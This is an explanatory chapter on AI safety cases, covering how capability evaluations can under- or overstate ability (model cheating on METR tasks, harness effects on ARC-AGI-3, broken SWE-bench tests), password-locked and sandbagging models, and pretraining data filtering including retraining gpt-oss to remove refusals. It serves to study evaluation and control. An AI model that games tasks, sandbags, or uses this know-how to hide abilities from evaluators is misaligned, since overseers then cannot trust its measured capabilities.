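METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

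An evaluator as cautious as MSHA, which counts every ignition against a circuit, would count cheating as success. Sol's score would then be beyond the end of the scale, and the developer would have no upper limit. If the harm is a cyberattack, the cheating is itself evidence of ability, since an attacker also has to find and exploit a flaw in a system. METR adds that the instructions and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different figures from the same model.

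### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a series of moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with that baseline, so a model that finishes a level with many wasted moves scores lower than one that plays efficiently.

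ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

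| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator with only the Standard harness could easily have mistaken 62.7% for something near Astra's limit, because from high effort upwards, each step added less than five points. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model scored 96.7% in the other harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard result. The best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000, so a bigger testing budget would not have revealed the problem.

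OpenAI had found the same effect in Sol two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Without retraining, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that a benchmark underrates its models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

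ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter shows how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An inability argument needs the highest score from any harness, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral one. Even a score of 99.9% does not set an upper limit on ability, since a model that nearly reaches the maximum might also manage harder games. Such a score does not prove broad ability either, since ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

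Comparing scores from the two harnesses causes a different error. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A model can also fail because the marking is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that AI companies have widely used to measure coding ability. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model cannot see.

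OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

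In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a valid solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests checked all of them. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

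The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model often failed. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed, so a limit in the benchmark could easily have looked like a limit in the models.

A simple positive control would have missed most of these flaws. The original programmer's fix passes the tests, but this does not show that they would accept a different correct solution.

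Other errors made scores too high. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so these must have been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that the parameter came from training data about a later version of the software.

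OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others are so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. Sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points of that score, so these models must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

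For a safety case, a test that is too strict is more dangerous than one that is too lax, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. A lax test, or a remembered answer, makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions.

### How much elicitation can add

Even with a sound test, the result depends on elicitation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to estimate how much it could add. They reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and having it choose the best of many answers. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each into the extra computing power that developers would need in training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well,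 once improved, as an ordinary model trained with a larger amount C′. The compute-equivalent gain is then:

C′ / C

For example, Toolformer had 6.7 billion parameters and could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing, so the gain from the tools was more than 20. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5. Extra training usually took less than 1% as much computing as the original training, so people who could not afford to train a leading model could still improve one.

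These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have favoured tests where the technique worked well, and many of the gains applied only to a narrow kind of task. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, so the figures do not show how much improvement is left. Davidson and colleagues' practical advice has held up better. They recommended treating test results as a lower bound and adding a "safety buffer", like the one Buhl and colleagues later included in their example.

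More recent work supports the first of these recommendations. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than a newer version of the model. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for the same reason.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied the effect of giving models more room to work in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Models could process far more tokens than usual, replace earlier work with a summary when the conversation grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the study allowed five million tokens, about 78 times the typical published limit of 64,000.

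The larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. An evaluator who gives every generation the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last, so a margin that was wide enough for one model may be too narrow for its successor.

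In part of the study, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again. How realistic this feedback is depends on the harm. An intruder can usually tell immediately whether a stolen password works, but a novice growing a virus may wait days to learn whether a step has worked. Evaluators of cyber abilities therefore have good reason to give the model feedback, even if it raises the score.

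McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and general, and regard the results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. They warn that a score may stop rising because of a time limit or poor handling of long conversations, rather than a limit in the model. Two models may also achieve together what neither can alone, so an upper limit for each would not be an upper limit for the pair.

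### Planting an ability to see whether testers find it

Evaluators can tell how much of a model's ability they have missed only if they know how much it has. Researchers can give a model a known ability and ask testers to recover it. Among checks on AI evaluations, this one most resembles the calibration circuit in a spark test.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how much performance there was to recover.

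Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in tasks that called for long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, restored only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it generates itself. This often worked in programming. In mathematics, the locked model hardly ever produced a correct answer because it was imitating a very weak model, so training had little to reward. Testers could also lack good demonstrations if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of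 the experts who write them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem for testers, in which one team prepared five models, two of them with a locked ability, and a second team had to work out which they were. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

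Yet fine-tuning on just one correct answer from the test restored both locked models to full performance. This was a poor way to identify them because it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. But an inability argument depends on the highest score testers can obtain, whatever the reason for the improvement, and doesn't require identifying locked models. For this purpose, the result is more encouraging than the team's record suggests.

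However, the demonstration had to come from a test affected by the locking. Taylor and colleagues also trained the locked models on tests where the models already performed normally, and this did not restore the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that examples from a subject they had never locked were not very effective. A developer who fine-tunes on a harmless proxy task because the harmful one cannot be demonstrated safely could therefore miss the harmful ability.

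*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explores a way to recover a hidden ability without the password or demonstrations. The researchers supply the opening words of the model's answer, which partly restores the ability. They then compare the model's internal activity with and without those words to find the attention heads (components that pass information between words) involved in hiding the ability. One of their test models should be especially hard to unlock because its training altered its internal activity as well as its answers.

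Planted abilities are a less faithful check than a calibration circuit, because they may be easier to recover than abilities a model acquired naturally. Sparks from the calibration circuit and the circuit under test ignite gas by the same physical process. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. The experiments also don't cover abilities that depend on better tools. A model that underperforms deliberately might also resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked model does not.

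The check is still useful when testers fail it. If they cannot recover an ability planted in a copy of the model, their failure to find other abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them, like a spark test whose calibration has failed. A developer could include the result of the check in a safety case.

### How long a margin lasts

A safety factor, such as the 1.5 that circuit assessors usually apply, could allow for some of these errors. If the time horizons of the best models double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. A margin of factor k therefore lasts:

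t = 4 × log₂ k months

For k = 1.5, that is 4 × 0.585, or about 2.3 months.

The calculation applies to successive models, because the time horizon of a model with fixed weights does not double every four months. A given model's margin shrinks when people find better harnesses, prompts or ways to fine-tune it, which can happen slowly or suddenly. For example, Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. A developer can use the doubling time to estimate how soon a new model is likely to exceed a margin set for an older one.

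The next table starts from METR's standard estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours, and shows the margin needed to cover each source of uncertainty.

| What the margin has to cover | Factor | Time until newer models use it up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific (the usual factor for circuits) | 1.5 | 2.3 months |
| The upper end of METR's interval, 40 hours | 3.5 | 7.3 months |
| The estimate without cheating attempts, 71 hours | 6.3 | 10.6 months |
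| The estimate with cheating counted as success, over 270 hours | At least 24 | At least 18 months |

A factor of 1.5 would not cover even the statistical uncertainty in METR's standard estimate. That factor is enough for circuits because ignition becomes much less likely as the current falls, as Cawley measured. Nobody has measured a similar relationship between a model's time horizon and the chance of a catastrophe, so it is unknown how much safety even a factor of 24 would provide.

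### When the gap is very large

A defender of inability arguments can reply that a developer does not always need a precise upper limit. If a harm requires a thousand times the ability a model has shown, a 24-fold error does not change the conclusion. Similarly, circuit assessors do not need an exact ignition curve for a circuit that stores a thousandth of the energy needed for ignition.

METR made judgements of this kind when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It put the model's 50% time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, a range of almost a factor of five. It did not need the exact figure to consider the model low-risk for automating AI research or for spreading copies of itself without human control.

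METR also concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, even though it had no robust time horizon for the model. It relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That is reasonable evidence, but METR inferred the size of Sol's lead from what earlier models could do and did not measure it. The inference would be least reliable for a model that improved much faster than the trend.

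The gap also has to be real, not a product of the test setup. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, but it was tested in the harness that discarded its reasoning after every action, so the score may understate its ability. A low score would be more convincing if testers first showed that their fine-tuning could recover a planted ability, and the model then also failed much easier versions of the task in several harnesses with large token budgets. A small or old model might well meet that standard for a serious cyberattack, but GPT-6 Astra could not, because it has already broken into the most heavily defended network AISI has built.

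## Removing a capability by filtering training data

A developer who cannot measure the upper limit of a model's ability can try to keep the model from learning a dangerous ability by removing the relevant text from its training data. Of the measures available for AI models, this is the closest to limiting the energy in a circuit at its source, because a prompt cannot bring out an ability the model never acquired. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the ability in place, as a flameproof enclosure leaves the spark. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities the model still has.

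Filtering is also the kind of development decision that Feakins and colleagues wanted to see in a safety case, because it gives a reason why the model lacks an ability. But while an engineer can calculate the largest current a resistor will allow, nobody can calculate from a list of deleted documents what a model will be unable to do, so the developer still has to train the model and test it.

### Deep Ignorance

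*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full dataset for some and filtered versions for others. To avoid working with dangerous information, they used proxy knowledge, such as facts about virology that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

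The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for words such as "pathogen" on a blocklist that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then identify which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

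In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. They compared a strict filter with a milder one only in the final phase, which covered 50 billion tokens. The strict filter removed 9.4% of that phase's documents, and the milder one, which used the classifier, removed 5.0%.

The standard test of this knowledge has four choices per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The team also used a second version of the test, in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

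The loss of knowledge also lasted longer under further training than the effects of other safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a topic. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

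This resistance is small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one such training run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since the proxy dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

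Adding documents with false information about biology was also meant to strengthen the filter, but it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics, possibly because the false documents still taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess well. A developer therefore cannot assume that a change to the data will have the intended effect.

### When the information comes from outside

A filtered model can still use the missing information if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could supply the same text. Circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied text in this way, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together.

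A circuit has a similar weakness. An instrument that stores little energy is still unsafe if its cable can bring in more, so it needs a safety barrier. The equivalent for a model would be a restriction on what it can search for or read. A developer can impose this restriction on a closed model but not on an open-weight one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a closed model access to sensitive databases only for trusted users.

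O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that depends on a search tool probably gives limited help, because a person could use the tool directly. This argument is convincing for simple facts, but less so when the hard part is choosing and combining information. In the trial with 153 novices, everyone had internet access, yet many participants in the AI group used the wrong DNA fragments. A model that could find the right papers and interpret them correctly might have helped those people even if it had learned nothing about the subject in training.

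### Filters that remove less, and filters that remove more

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model had gained over chance:

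(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filter caused no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge, including chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model had scored less than nine points above chance on the test of harmful knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew much more. Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the harmful knowledge further training would restore.

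Chen and colleagues also found that proxy tests can be misleading. They ranked classifiers by how well each recognised harmful documents that an AI model had written for the test. Adding the top-ranked classifier as a second stage made the filter worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained without a filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

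Removing whole documents can also miss short passages. GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, such as biology. To measure the effect, they compared the computing used to train the filtered model, C_filtered, with the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well, C_unfiltered:

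slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

The slowdown is the reverse of the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used for elicitation. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was more than 7,000-fold when Rathi and Radford removed tokens and about 30-fold when they removed whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little of their knowledge of biology.

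The slowdown was greater in larger models. According to Maiwald and colleagues, another group found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging because a filter that only worked on small models would be of little use. But all these models are smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

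Outsiders know little about how developers filter the training data of commercial models. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Some filters have aims other than removing a capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. A safety case could not rely on the statement that a developer "filtered harmful content" without details of what the filter removed and how the developer tested the result.

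### Viral sequences in biology models

Filtering training data is the usual safeguard for AI models trained on genetic or protein sequences, whose developers typically publish the weights. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but its developers left out viruses that can infect human cells. The omission weakened its predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

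Researchers have since trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes and improved some of the abilities its developers had tried to exclude. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the improvement does not show how much of the lost ability returned, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Any developer who trains only a filtered model has the same problem, because a low score could be due to the filter, or the model might have scored badly without it.

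Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of a protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew, the filtered version improved 99% as much as the unfiltered version on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. At the largest size, most of the loss was in a single virus family, the retroviruses.

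Further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took at most about 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training, and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the cost of data would not be an obstacle here, though it might be for a language model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

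These tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not how much any version of the model could contribute to a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects the two.

### A worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, it trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe removing the model's refusals and then training it on biology and hacking tasks. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

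The biology training substantially improved the model's scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. Even so, it scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold for biology. The hacking training made little difference. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model did not reach High in either field.

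This resembles the assessment of a circuit with countable faults applied. The table shows where the two assessments differ.

| | Intrinsically safe circuit | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor assumes | A set number of faults, in the worst combination | A skilled attacker who retrains the model |
| What the result is compared with | The energy or current that ignites gas | Test scores of o3, other models and human experts |
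| Margin | Usually 1.5 on current or voltage | None specified |
| Changes after approval | The finding lapses if somebody alters the circuit | The finding has to hold however users alter the model |

The last and most serious difference is that an open-weight model has no infallible component, because anyone who downloads it can change any of its weights. In circuit standards, an infallible component is a part that assessors can assume will not fail in certain ways, because those failures are too improbable. Wallace and colleagues could try only some of the possible changes to the weights. They used simple harnesses and a fairly small set of training tasks, and they did not add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

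The comparison with o3 also leaves the margin unclear. A model that roughly equals o3 is probably below the threshold too, but nobody measured how far below it o3 was. OpenAI also gave weight to existing open-weight models scoring about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

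Despite these limits, the study is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone would be. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts.

The study also tested a mild form of filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without this reduction. The two performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no clear effect. A circuit designer knows that halving the current in a coil cuts the stored energy by three-quarters, but there is no similar rule for how much capability a model loses when its training data is cut.

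### Facts and general skills

The case for filtering is strongest when a harm depends on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. By contrast, they say, filtering has not reliably prevented tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

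The protein models give this view some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had not made up for the missing data by learning from related viruses. But the largest filtered model still gained some of the capability its developers wanted to exclude when it was trained on permitted data. After the team trained it to predict mutations in non-viral proteins only, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214 (a perfect score is 1), closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead by 0.091.

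The case against filtering is that many dangerous abilities do not depend on a separate body of facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about a subject, whereas a developer wants to remove the text that makes the model capable. Some of that text may not mention the subject. A model that reasons well might also work out a missing fact or, as *Deep Ignorance* showed, read it in a document.

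Hacking is the clearest example. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, the usual causes were poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Better general skills would have solved these problems, but more knowledge of hacking would not. The Astra models that broke into AISI's hardened network designed experiments and repaired their own tools, as any good programmer does. Removing accounts of past attacks from the training data might slow such a model down, but it would leave those general skills intact.

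Defenders of filtering can reply that slowing a model down is useful. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, giving monitoring software more chances to notice. This is a reasonable argument for filtering a closed model, but it is a control argument that depends on the monitor, so it no longer applies once somebody runs the model without one.

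Filtering can therefore support an inability argument about a weapon that requires specialised knowledge, provided that the developer tests the model with search tools and, if the weights are open, after hostile retraining. It is much less suited to cyberattacks, because a filter that removed every skill useful for hacking would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming, and few customers would want that model. For knowledge with both good and bad uses, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving approved users a complete one. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the knowledge back later without training a second model from scratch.
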